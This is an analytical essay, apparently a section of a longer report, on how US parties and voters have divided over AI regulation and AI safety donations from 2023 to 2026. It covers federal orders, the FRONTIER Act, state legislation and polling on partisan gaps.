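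Crypto has become a partisan issue to some extent, but Trump is a likelier cause than Fairshake. Faverio (2026), in *About 1 in 5 Americans have used crypto*, reports from a Pew survey that Republicans and Democrats were equally likely to have used crypto until recently. By January 2026, 22 percent of Republicans had used it, up from 16 percent in 2021, while Democrats had stayed at 17 percent. Coinlive, a crypto news site, describes a survey in which 47 percent of voters thought the Republican Party was friendlier to crypto and about 14 percent thought the Democratic Party was. Coinlive is a weak source, but the gap is large. Few people could have formed this view from Fairshake by name, because only 3 percent of people in an April 2026 poll for Politico recognised it, according to *Fairshake and AI PACs pour $100m into midterms*.

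Democrats view the crypto industry more negatively than Republicans do, but in both parties more voters dislike it than like it. *New Bipartisan Polling Shows Voters are Concerned about Crypto Influence* (Lake, Mermin and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2026 survey of 1,000 likely voters, conducted for two groups critical of crypto. It found that 63 percent of Democrats and 41 percent of Republicans viewed the industry unfavourably, while only 30 percent of Republicans viewed it favourably. A large majority of Democrats, and 54 percent of Republicans, said they would be less likely to vote for a candidate who took a lot of crypto money. People are more likely to say this to pollsters than to act on it, but the result suggests that voters dislike the money whichever party gets it.

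The crypto industry also has allies in both parties. Stand With Crypto, its advocacy group, counts 226 members of the incoming House as friendly to crypto. Democrats will hold the majority, which leaves Republicans with at most 217 seats, so at least nine of the 226 must be Democrats.

### Why three lobbies can't settle it

Three cases are a small sample, and these weren't picked at random; they are famous because the fights were so public. The Astral Codex Ten post describes the ordinary PAC as one that gives to candidates who are sure to win and to both sides in close races, and mentions a real estate group that is among the country's largest but that almost nobody has heard of. Issues like real estate may stay bipartisan because both parties get the money, or because voters never think about them. A proper test would need many such little-known lobbies, as well as causes that gave to one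 party before the parties had divided on the issue. Neither the NRA nor the environmental groups, whose spending favoured Democrats long after voters had split, quite fit that second description.

All three lobbies also defend something that already exists, whether gun owners' rights, the US alliance with Israel or the crypto industry's profits. They have supporters with a personal stake, and a Republican strategist told the Los Angeles Times that the NRA would keep its influence because its members "contribute and they vote". AI safety donors want new rules, and most of the people those rules would protect don't yet base their votes on the subject.

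The difference matters most in the Senate, where 41 senators can usually block a bill. The NRA could lose nearly every Democrat and still stop gun laws whenever Republicans held 41 seats. Crypto companies needed 60 votes to pass the Clarity Act, more than Republicans had. AI safety donors need only 41 senators to stop Congress from overriding state AI laws, and one party might supply them, but they would need 60 to pass a federal testing law.

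## Where Republicans and Democrats have stood on AI regulation since 2023

President Joe Biden issued the first broad federal rules on advanced AI on 30 October 2023, about two years before the Public First network started. Fortune (2024) reported that Donald Trump soon signalled on the campaign trail that he would scrap them. Most of Republican leaders' opposition to AI rules dates from before late 2025, but it should have begun, or at least hardened, after that if AI safety money had caused it.

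### Biden's order and the promise to repeal it

Biden regulated AI by executive order, an instruction to federal agencies that a later president can cancel. He used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents some power over industry, to make developers of the most powerful models share safety test results with the government. According to Defense One (2024), the order also led to a rule against discrimination by AI systems in health programmes and to guidance for agencies that use AI to decide on benefits. The order therefore tied the testing of powerful models to civil rights, on which the parties already disagreed.

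Senators from both parties worked together on AI at the time. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, ran a series of forums with another Democrat, Martin Heinrich, and two Republicans, Mike Rounds and Todd Young. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed a licensing system for the most advanced models, which would have gone further than Biden's order. Neither effort produced a general AI law.

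In their July 2024 platform, Republicans promised to repeal Biden's order, which they said imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas on the development of this technology". Grant notes in *Trump Will Champion AI as Top Economic Priority* that the promise appears in the chapter on the economy. The party objected to the order's politics and its burden on business, and did not mention its safety testing rules, which a repeal would also end.

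Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office, and signed a replacement three days later. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America's AI Leadership* (2025) describes Biden's policy as "onerous and unnecessary government control". Eric Gastfriend of the non-profit Americans for Responsible Innovation told Fortune (2025) that agencies had by then frozen work on Biden's AI policies. In February Vice President JD Vance told an international summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. In June the commerce secretary renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

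Some people in the AI safety movement think it alienated Trump's supporters in these years by working closely with Biden's officials. If so, balanced campaign donations would probably not have prevented the damage, which came from policy work and personal ties. Others doubt that the movement's choices mattered much, because they expect the parties to split over any issue that voters care about.

### The 99–1 vote

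In 2025 Republicans in Congress put a ten-year ban on state AI regulation into their budget bill. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas championed the ban and negotiated a softer version with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, who then withdrew from the deal. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 for an amendment by Blackburn and the Democrat Maria Cantwell to remove the ban, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*.

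Blackburn told MeriTalk that the ban could let technology companies "exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". She wanted Congress to pass laws on children's online safety and privacy before it overrode the states, so she was not against preemption in principle. PBS reported that a majority of Republican governors had also opposed the ban in a letter led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, Trump's former press secretary.

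The 99-1 vote exaggerates how much Republican senators agreed. Cruz voted to remove the ban after his compromise collapsed. He blamed its failure on China, California's governor and left-wing groups that wanted to impose "woke AI", according to Newser's *Big Bill's AI Regulatory Ban Was Shot Down 99-1*, and did not mention the Republican governors. Some senators may have wanted strict AI rules, while others may have cared about states' rights or seen no point in defending a ban that was going to fail. The vote is good evidence that both parties disliked blocking state laws without replacing them, but weak evidence of how many Republicans wanted to regulate AI companies.

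### The White House tries again

By November 2025 the White House was again pushing to preempt state AI laws. In Weigel (2025), *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, Michael Toscano of the conservative Institute for Family Studies blames the unpopularity of Trump's AI policy on David Sacks, whose interests he thinks conflict with those of Trump's voters. Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican congresswoman from Georgia, wrote that states must keep the right to make laws on AI.

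On 11 December Trump acted without Congress, ordering the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws and barring states with "onerous" ones from some federal broadband money. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a statement that federal rules can override state laws like Colorado's. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor an agency can cancel state laws in this way.

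The White House also intervened against a bill by a Republican, Doug Fiefia, a Utah legislator who once worked at Google. The bill would have made the largest AI developers publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days, and it cleared a House committee unanimously. On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and that the bill was "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), and the bill died. In June Fiefia won a primary against a sitting Republican state senator by 69.5 percent to 30.5. The White House's opposition evidently didn't keep him from winning, though many things decide a local primary.

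House leaders sided with the White House. Steve Scalise, the Republican majority leader, told CNBC that overriding state laws would be "the foundation of anything we do" on AI.

The administration took some steps towards oversight. In early June 2026 it issued an order asking developers for early access to their models (FedScoop, *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*). But in September, as AI companies disclosed serious safety incidents, Trump said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to Axios. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described him as still opposed to regulation. On 29 September he and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors, which nobody can enforce in court.

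The timing makes it unlikely that AI safety money caused this hostility. Trump had promised the repeal, carried it out and backed a ban on state rules before either super PAC network existed. His December 2025 order came after Public First had started, but it revived an idea from the previous spring. Money could still have hardened his position afterwards. But the Utah letter targeted a Republican's bill in a Republican state, so anger about donations to Democrats seems an unlikely motive unless White House officials already saw AI safety as a Democratic cause, whoever proposed it.

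### Bills with sponsors from both parties

In the House, the main safety bill came from a Republican and a Democrat. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican with a graduate degree in AI, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026. As a single bill, it would have gone to as many as eight committees, so they split it up (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). By mid-September, eleven of the resulting bills had passed the science committee, but none had reached a vote of the full House.

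They introduced the safety rules on 23 July as the FRONTIER Act, with Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, among the original cosponsors. Companies that use more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model would have to publish information about their models, write plans for severe risks, report safety incidents and submit to independent audits. The commerce secretary could order a developer to suspend work on a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

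In exchange, the bill would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in the areas it covers. Much of what Fiefia proposed for Utah would become a federal requirement, but Utah could not impose it itself. Trahan's office said the bill would make the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois federal. Opponents included 203 state lawmakers from 42 states, who had signed a letter in June against the draft's three-year freeze on state laws. Fiefia, one of the signers, later said that "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

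Members of the two parties have also cooperated on narrower bills. Hawley and Blumenthal want AI data centres to have their own power supply so that households don't pay for it. Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, would let people sue the developers and operators of AI agents that hack into computer systems. House leaders of both parties supported using the annual defence bill to limit sales of advanced chips to China, even though the Trump administration had approved many such sales.

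### Democrats disagree about how far to go

In April 2026 Democratic strategists were advising candidates not to antagonise the AI industry's super PACs, and only a handful of progressives had made AI regulation a large part of their campaigns. Alex Jacquez, a former Biden adviser, said that in many races it would be "easier to say nothing" (Wilkins 2026, *Democrats Warned Not to Upset Multi-Million Dollar AI Lobbyists*). Industry money was probably discouraging Democrats from taking up the issue at that point.

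Democratic governors have also weakened AI laws, including New York's RAISE Act. Colorado passed a broad law in 2024, and the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI later sued over it. On 14 May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notices to consumers. The privacy group EPIC said the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

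Progressives want far more regulation. In September Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, and Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the House progressives, proposed banning the release of superintelligent AI and pausing advanced development until a new federal agency exists. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez has a bill to halt data-centre construction. Other Democrats want something in between. Ted Lieu of California wants companies to be able to shut their systems down, and Mark Warner of Virginia wants a federal standards agency to lead model testing. Trahan's position is arguably closer to that of Obernolte, a Republican, than to that of Sanders.

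### What divided state legislators before ChatGPT

State legislatures dealt with AI before national leaders paid it much attention, so they show how the parties approached it without strong cues from those leaders. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (2026) studied them between 2019 and 2022. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff emailed 7,355 state legislators in December 2021, and 129 in 44 states replied. Republicans made up 65 percent of the sample, compared with 54 percent of all legislators.

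Republicans and Democrats were equally likely to think that governments should start regulating AI now, and 65 percent of the whole sample thought so. About 76 percent of Democrats and 70 percent of Republicans considered AI's social and ethical risks a major concern. The second most popular proposal was to require companies to assess the risks of certain products, with 45 percent in favour and no clear party difference. The parties disagreed about how strict the rules should be. About 67 percent of Democrats preferred formal government regulation, compared with 38 percent of Republicans. Most Republicans wanted looser oversight, and they gave much more weight than Democrats to the views of private companies.

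About 2 percent of the legislators contacted responded, and those already interested in AI were probably more likely to answer, so the survey may overstate concern. The party gap over formal regulation is large enough to take more seriously, and it existed years before anyone set up a super PAC for AI safety.

Jacobson and her colleagues then traced how a few AI laws passed, to find what makes legislators fall back on their usual party positions. They call these partisan triggers and name four: how legislators define the problem, which policy tool they propose, who takes part in the debate, and which established policy area the issue becomes attached to.

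Idaho's law concerned software that estimates the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. The Republican sponsor's bill at first required proof that the software was free of bias, but opponents denied that racial bias was a problem. He dropped that requirement and kept one letting the public inspect how the software worked. The Republican-dominated legislature passed the bill unanimously. Bail companies had helped write it, because they lose business when courts release people without bail. An industry threatened by AI can therefore persuade Republicans to support regulation.

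In Illinois, some Republicans' support for AI regulation depended on the policy tool. Both parties supported a 2019 law requiring employers to tell applicants and get their consent before using AI to analyse video interviews. In 2021 Democrats proposed that employers who relied on AI to choose whom to interview should report applicants' race to the state. A small group of Republicans voted against the bill, though it had no penalties.

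Colorado's two laws had different supporters. In 2021, twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups testified for limits on AI in insurance pricing. Ten insurance associations, two chambers of commerce and two insurance agents opposed the bill or asked for large changes, and it passed on a party-line vote. A year later, six academics supported limits on facial recognition by police and schools, and only two witnesses opposed them. That bill was stricter but won some Republican votes, including from vocal opponents of the insurance bill. Jacobson and her colleagues also credit its sponsors with linking the issue to schools as well as policing, because party positions on policing were more fixed.

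It is hard to say which trigger divided the parties, because the bills differed in several ways. The insurance bill, for example, regulated private firms, while the facial recognition bill regulated public bodies. The study covers only laws that passed, so it can't show whether a trigger caused a bill to fail. But it gives a plausible account of how an issue becomes partisan without help from campaign donors. The study predicted that agreement would fade as companies learned to lobby together and legislators moved from simple disclosure to stronger rules.

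### The same triggers in Washington

National politics fits this account fairly well.

| Trigger | Brought the parties together | Pushed them apart |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of the problem | Harm to children; China's access to chips | Bias, and complaints about "woke AI" |
| Policy tool | Audits and incident reports in the FRONTIER Act | A ban on superintelligence and a pause in development |
| People taking part | Governors and parents in the 2025 fight over state laws | Technology investors close to the White House |
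| Area of policy | National security; electricity bills | Civil rights |

Blackburn's concern for "creators" resembles the Idaho case, since Tennessee has a large music industry that AI could undercut. Cruz tried to discredit state AI laws by linking them to "woke AI", but this did not persuade Republican governors, who were defending their own laws.

Two cases fit the study poorly. The White House opposed Fiefia's bill even though the bill relied on published plans and incident reports, which the study suggests Republicans would accept. Hawley supports stricter tools than many Democrats do. A president can set a party line that outweighs the details of a bill, as the studies of Trump's influence on Republican voters would suggest, but a senator with his own following can ignore that line.

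Donors could also act as a trigger if they became conspicuous in the debate, though donations are not on the list. Josh Vlasto, of the Leading the Future network, told Weigel in 2025 that Alex Bores was a "catspaw" of effective altruism, a movement that tries to use money and careers to do the most good and to which many AI safety donors have ties. If Republicans heard often enough that such donors were behind AI bills, they might react as Colorado's Republicans perhaps did to the civil rights groups. So far, industry groups have mostly made this charge in Democratic primaries, where it does little to make AI safety look like a Democratic cause.

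### The 2026 campaign

Democrats found that AI was a useful campaign issue before the safety networks had spent much. Weigel reports that in the state and local elections of November 2025 they won wherever they campaigned on limits to AI, which often meant demanding that companies pay for the power their data centres use. The issue fitted the party's existing message about the cost of living and its habit of attacking billionaires.

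Over the next year, that became the Democrats' main position on technology. Miller and colleagues describe how Gina Hinojosa in Texas and Sherrod Brown in Ohio used voters' unease about data centres to help beat Republican incumbents. Manny Rutinel, who won a House seat in Colorado, made his record on state AI laws central to his campaign. But most candidates talked far more about electricity bills, jobs and children's use of chatbots than about testing the most powerful models. It is unclear whether voters who came to see opposition to data centres as Democratic will also see safety tests that way.

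Republicans saw the political danger of data centres before election day. An internal memo from the committee that runs their Senate campaigns called them a "sleeper issue for the entire election cycle", according to Common Dreams' *GOP Accused of Trying to 'Pull Wool Over the Eyes'*. Governor Greg Abbott of Texas promised to audit technology companies' use of the grid and to seek an end to their tax breaks. In Wisconsin, the campaign of Tom Tiffany, the Republican candidate for governor, attacked his opponent as "Data Center David", although the two men's policies were nearly the same. Candidates from both parties campaigned on worries about AI, according to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026).

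Much of the Democrats' shift towards AI regulation happened while safety groups were spending, and those groups helped some supporters of regulation through Democratic primaries. But they had little to do with the anger over data centres or with Trump's decision to take the industry's side. Rob Flaherty, a Democratic strategist, said the issue was "a jump ball" at the start of the cycle and that Trump had since given Democrats the lead, according to the Associated Press' *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda* (2026). Flaherty has a reason to overstate his party's advantage, but he is also describing a strategy. If Democrats follow it, they will have an interest in keeping their differences with Republicans sharp.

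Flaherty's group, Tomorrow Together, spent $6.5 million in the midterms on candidates who wanted more regulation. It is now spending at least $1.1 million on research into how to talk to voters about AI before 2028. Another group that campaigned for regulation, Guardrails Alliance, blamed "the Trump administration and Republicans" for siding with the industry. These groups probably do more to make AI regulation a partisan issue than a donor who pays for an ad about a candidate's health care record. But one of their allies, the Democratic data analyst David Shor, told the same party gathering that AI is a rare issue on which voters of both parties want regulation.

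### After the Republican losses

Some Republicans want their party to end its alliance with the technology industry. In *الولايات المتحدة تنقلب على أباطرة وادي السيليكون*, a Financial Times report published in Arabic by the newspaper *Al Bayan*, Miller and Morris found activists who blamed that alliance for the defeat. Brendan Steinhauser, a veteran Republican strategist, said the party should distance itself from Musk, Sacks and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Amy Kremer, who helped to organise Trump's rally on 6 January 2021, said Republicans had gambled on AI money and ignored their voters. Janet Kelly, a Virginia Republican who leads the Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative group that favours AI regulation, said voters expected very quick action. Greta Joynes, a Republican lobbyist for technology clients, told Miller and colleagues that the party's "beat China" message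 had not resonated.

Hawley went furthest, urging Senate Republicans in the week after the election to use their last six weeks in the majority to pass a temporary halt on data centres, according to Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026). Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida, whom many expect to run for president, has also broken with Trump on AI. If a strong backlash against safety donors were under way, ambitious Republicans would have little to gain by siding with the donors. But they may be responding to voters, and might have moved sooner without the donations. Trump has not changed his mind, and none of these Republicans speaks for the party while he is president.

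Democrats will still need Republican votes in the new Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that they will hold 56 Senate seats and at least 259 House seats. They need four Republican senators to reach 60 votes. To override a veto, they would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives, if everyone voted. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) sees the threat of a veto as a chance to keep any new law light.

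Republicans and Democrats still cooperate on some AI issues. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that includes protections against data centres raising electricity prices. More than two dozen House members have joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran chairs with Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer.

The FRONTIER Act is in more trouble. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a new version that would override only weaker state laws. It would also extend incident reporting and require audits when AI systems help to build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without him. Jacobson and her colleagues warned of this kind of agreement, in which one party accepts mild rules to prevent stronger ones and the other treats them as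 a first step. From January, Democrats can pass the new version in the House on their own. If Trahan does go ahead without Obernolte, they would need four Republican votes in the Senate for a bill that its Republican author no longer supported.

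## What Republican and Democratic voters think about AI

Breaking with Trump on AI is risky for a Republican politician only if Republican voters agree with Trump, and polls seem to conflict on whether they do. One reason is that a poll on "views about AI" may measure any of four things: whether people worry about AI, whether they want rules for it, whether they trust the government to make those rules, or which party they trust on the subject.

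A Republican and a Democrat could both worry about AI and want the government to test powerful models, while only the Republican trusts the Trump administration to run the tests and each thinks their own party would handle AI better. Pollsters would correctly report that the parties agree if they asked about worry or rules, and that they are deeply divided if they asked about trust.

### What people worry about

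In June 2025, 50 percent of Republicans and 51 percent of Democrats told the Pew Research Center that they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life (Anderson and Bishop 2025, *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*). Pew has asked Americans this question since 2021. It surveyed 5,023 adults, recruited by random sampling of home addresses, and counted independents who lean towards a party as members of it.

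In 2023, 59 percent of Republicans and 46 percent of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI. Republican concern then fell by 9 points, while Democratic concern, which had been only 31 percent in 2021, kept rising, so the two parties were about equally worried by June 2025. If both trends have continued, Democrats are now more worried than Republicans. The change of president may have contributed to these shifts, since Trump promotes AI. Safety donors' super PACs can't have contributed, because none existed yet.

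People can be "more concerned than excited" about AI because they dislike chatbots in customer service or because they fear human extinction. The parties differ more when pollsters ask about particular harms. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed 1,330 adult citizens in February and March 2026. Among those with jobs, 50 percent of Democrats and 32 percent of Republicans worried that they would lose their job or some of their hours to AI, according to ScienceBlog's *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse*.

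*New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) summarises a more detailed study of these economic fears by Sophie Borwein, Beatrice Magistro and three colleagues. They asked roughly 6,000 adults in the United States and Canada how AI would affect prices, product quality and jobs, and whether it would help workers or replace them. They then used latent class analysis, which groups people by patterns in their answers rather than by age or income, and found four sets of beliefs. The most optimistic group expected AI to help workers and make products cheaper and better. The group that felt most threatened expected companies to replace workers to save money, and expected consumers to lose out too.

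These beliefs predicted which policies people wanted. Those who felt threatened preferred measures to slow or stop job losses, including heavy regulation or bans on some systems, while optimists preferred funding for retraining and education. The beliefs were also related to people's existing politics, and Borwein and her colleagues think politicians could easily exploit that. Dolan gives no figures for the size of the party gap, and the survey was done only once, in two countries. It was also about the economy, and someone who expects AI to create jobs may still want the government to test it. Annenberg found that 43 percent of people who expected AI to be very good for the country thought the government had done too little to regulate it.

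Data centres worry more people than almost anything else about AI. Gallup reported in May 2026 that 70 percent of Americans opposed building one in their community. In an August survey reported in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), 76 percent of Democrats, 67 percent of independents and 52 percent of Republicans were opposed. When the 1,000 respondents explained their views in their own words, about 28 percent mentioned harm to the environment, 15 percent their quality of life and 10 percent the cost of water and electricity. Only 13 percent expressed a general distrust of AI or its industry. PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) describes a poll in which concern about AI's environmental effects had grown over the past year.

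Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican strategist, thinks opposition to data centres reflects deeper fears about losing work and paying more for energy. He has a professional interest in the subject, as he now runs the Alliance for Secure AI. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) offers some support for his view, reporting that voters who thought AI would do more harm than good also opposed having a data centre nearby. But people can oppose a data centre because of its noise or water use without having any opinion on whether AI could escape human control.

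None of these figures measures worry about catastrophe. That worry could become partisan if politicians of one party talk about it most. In his victory speech, the Democratic senator Jon Ossoff, a possible presidential candidate, accused technology leaders of building bunkers while warning that their products risk "human extinction", NDTV Profit reports. Republicans who first hear about extinction from him may react as other Republicans did to Gore on climate change.

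### Support for rules

Of the AI policies in the polls, testing advanced AI is probably the closest to what safety donors want. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute, a Washington group that favours stricter rules, asked 1,007 likely voters about a "formal review process" for the most advanced models before companies can release them widely. According to Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?*, 64 percent of Republicans, 76 percent of Democrats and 63 percent of independents supported it.

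The question was easy to agree with because it didn't mention any cost, delay or increase in government power. Trump's order on early access to models was only eight days old, so some Republicans may have thought they were agreeing with him. The margin of error was 4.2 points for the whole sample. If each party made up about a third of the sample, the margin for each would be about 7 points, and the true gap between them could be from almost nothing to more than 20 points. Even so, it is unlikely that most Republicans opposed the idea.

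Annenberg asked instead whether the government had done too little to regulate AI, and 77 percent of Democrats and 53 percent of Republicans thought so. That 24-point gap is large, although ScienceBlog describes the two parties as agreeing "in roughly equal measure". Some of the gap may have nothing to do with AI, because saying in 2026 that the government has done too little is a criticism of Trump's government, which Democrats would criticise on most subjects.

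A third poll, *Trump and AI* (2026), surveyed 1,007 likely voters online in mid-September 2026 on whether they put safety or innovation first. Eighty percent of Democrats and 73 percent of Republicans chose safety. This was probably the easiest of the three questions for Republicans to agree with, because most people like safety and they gave up nothing by choosing it.

The partisan gaps in these polls were 24 points in early spring, 12 in June and 7 in September. The pollsters asked different questions, so the decline doesn't show that the parties are converging, and the gaps could easily have come in the reverse order. To find out whether the 2026 spending widened the gap, a pollster would need to have asked the same question, in the same words, before and after it.

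Local elected officials are not typical voters, but they are closer to them than members of Congress are. In *Local US officials’ views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 524 local officials in spring 2022 and repeated the questions with 504 a year later. The share who thought the government should regulate AI rose from 43 to 68 percent among Republicans and from 75 to 84 percent among Democrats, so the gap between the parties fell from 32 points to 16. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, and Biden's order on AI came about four months after the second. Officials in both parties had similar expectations about most of AI's risks and benefits but disagreed more about policy. Democrats were more supportive of almost every policy, including rules to make sure that AI systems are safe and fair.

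The officials' answers suggest that Republicans can quickly come to support regulation when a technology suddenly becomes prominent and no party leader has yet told them what to think. The answers don't show whether that support would last if a Republican president opposed it.

### Trust in the regulator

In March 2025, two months after Trump returned to office, Pew asked 3,605 adults whether they trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. According to Anderson and Bishop, 54 percent of Republicans trusted it a lot or some, compared with 36 percent of Democrats. Democrats were more likely to trust the European Union, at 54 percent compared with a third of Republicans. Most people in both parties distrusted China.

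Some Republicans may trust Trump's government to regulate AI because they expect it to write careful rules, and others because they expect it to write hardly any, so the first result isn't evidence that Republicans favor regulation more. The answers on Europe suggest that people were mostly thinking about who would be in charge.

Many Democratic voters might like the FRONTIER Act's power to halt work on a dangerous model but not want Trump's commerce secretary to have it. Republicans could feel the same way under a Democratic president. A regulator that neither party controls might avoid some of this distrust, though voters may not believe that any agency is independent.

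Many Republican voters also know little about Trump's record on AI, or at least haven't made up their minds about it. In *Trump and AI*, 77 percent of them approved of how he was doing his job, but only 40 percent approved of his handling of AI policy, while 18 percent disapproved and 42 percent weren't sure. Some 28 percent thought he put safety ahead of innovation, though his speeches suggest otherwise. Among Democrats, 86 percent disapproved of his AI policy and 4 percent approved.

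Republican voters haven't yet followed Trump on AI the way strong Republicans followed him in Barber and Pope's experiment. Perhaps many of them haven't heard his position. If so, their support for testing could weaken as they learn it, and safety groups shouldn't assume that today's majority will last. If they already know his position and disagree with it, their support is stronger than it looks.

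### Which party voters trust on AI

Voters don't clearly trust either party more on AI. A New York Times/Siena poll in September 2026 gave Republicans a small lead over Democrats on which party would handle AI better, the only good news for Republicans in the poll, according to *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026). Two months later, the campaign group Climate Power publicised a Hart Research exit poll in which Democrats led by 21 points on AI data centres among battleground voters (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center*, 2026).

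These results are compatible, because the two polls covered different voters and different subjects. Climate Power also has an interest in showing that opposition to data centres wins votes. But it wouldn't be surprising if Democrats had an advantage with voters on data centres while neither party yet had one on AI in general.

Annenberg's researchers asked whether Kamala Harris, the Democrat who lost to Trump in 2024, would have done a better job than him on various issues. The parties' answers were 65 points apart on AI, the smallest gap of any issue, compared with 75 on immigration and 76 on inflation. The AI gap was still nearly three times as large as the one over whether the government had done too little. Naming two politicians was apparently enough to split people who otherwise often agreed. But 24 percent thought Harris and Trump would have done about the same on AI, compared with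 7 percent on immigration. Matt Levendusky, a political scientist at the university, thinks this means either party could still win voters over by convincing them it has the right approach.

The table shows how much the gap depends on the question. A plus sign means that the share was higher among Democrats.

| Question | Pollster or source | Date | Republicans | Democrats | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
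| More concerned than excited about AI | Pew | 2023 | 59% | 46% | −13 |
| More concerned than excited about AI | Pew | June 2025 | 50% | 51% | +1 |
| Worried that AI will cost them work (employed people) | Annenberg | Feb–Mar 2026 | 32% | 50% | +18 |
| Oppose a data centre in their community | Talking Points Memo | Aug 2026 | 52% | 76% | +24 |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg | Feb–Mar 2026 | 53% | 77% | +24 |
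| Support formal review of advanced models | AI Policy Institute | June 2026 | 64% | 76% | +12 |
| Put safety before innovation | *Trump and AI* | Sept 2026 | 73% | 80% | +7 |
| Trust the United States to regulate AI | Pew | Mar 2025 | 54% | 36% | −18 |
| Approve of Trump's handling of AI policy | *Trump and AI* | Sept 2026 | 40% | 4% | −36 |

In every 2026 question about AI rules, majorities of Republicans and Democrats took the same side. Views on AI rules are somewhat polarized, but it would be hard to guess someone's party from whether they want formal review. By the AI Policy Institute's figures, among equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats, 54 percent of those who support formal review would be Democrats.

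### The exit poll, and whether AI moved votes

After the midterms, many commentators argued that AI had helped Democrats win. They most often cited the NBC News exit poll. *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, by Nazzaro and Frazin, reports that 23 percent of voters in the poll called AI data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33 percent called them a "major" factor. Together, these voters made up 56 percent of the total and voted for Democrats by 65 percent to 33.

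The margin is hard to interpret without knowing how everyone else voted. NPR's *The midterms were the largest win for either party in 50 years* (2026) reports that Democrats won 56 percent of the national House vote and Republicans won 42 percent. By early December the Democratic lead was 14.2 points, according to Political Wire's *Democrats’ National Lead Keeps Growing* (2026).

Out of every 100 voters, 56 cared about data centres, and 65 percent of those, or about 36.4, voted for Democrats. Democrats received 56 votes in all, so the remaining 19.6 came from the other 44 voters, about 45 percent of that group. The same calculation for Republicans gives 23.5 votes from this group, or about 53 percent.

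| Voters | Share of all voters | Voted Democratic | Voted Republican |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called AI data centres a crucial or major factor | 56% | 65% | 33% |
| Everyone else (calculated) | 44% | 45% | 53% |
| All voters | 100% | 56% | 42% |

The 45 percent figure combines an exit poll with the official count, and rounding alone could move it by about two points either way. But voters who said data centres mattered clearly favoured Democrats, backing them by 32 points, while the rest backed Republicans by about 8.

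The exit poll does not show that data centres won the election for Democrats. About 65 percent of the people who voted Democratic called data centres a crucial or major factor, compared with 44 percent of the people who voted Republican. But Democrats are more likely to oppose data centres, so even if everyone had chosen a candidate for reasons unrelated to AI, more Democrats than Republicans would call data centres a major factor when asked afterwards.

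Voters could also tick as many factors as they liked. When an NBC poll in October asked for the single most important issue facing the country, only 3 percent chose AI data centres. Nazzaro and Frazin list the economy, fuel prices, corruption and the state of democracy as voters' top concerns. Strength In Numbers' *Trump wasn't on the ballot, but Trumpism was* (2026) attributes the result to many causes, starting with Trump's unpopularity, which its author thinks cost Republicans more than a president's party normally loses in a midterm.

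The August survey is better evidence because it comes closer to showing that concern about data centres was linked to voting among people who were otherwise alike. Opponents of data centres preferred the Democratic House candidate by 48 percent to 25, and they were still more likely to support Democrats after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographic traits. But the researchers didn't rule out that dislike of Trump, who loudly defends data centres, led people both to oppose the buildings and to vote for Democrats. Some voters may also have liked a Democratic candidate first and then adopted the candidate's position on data centres.

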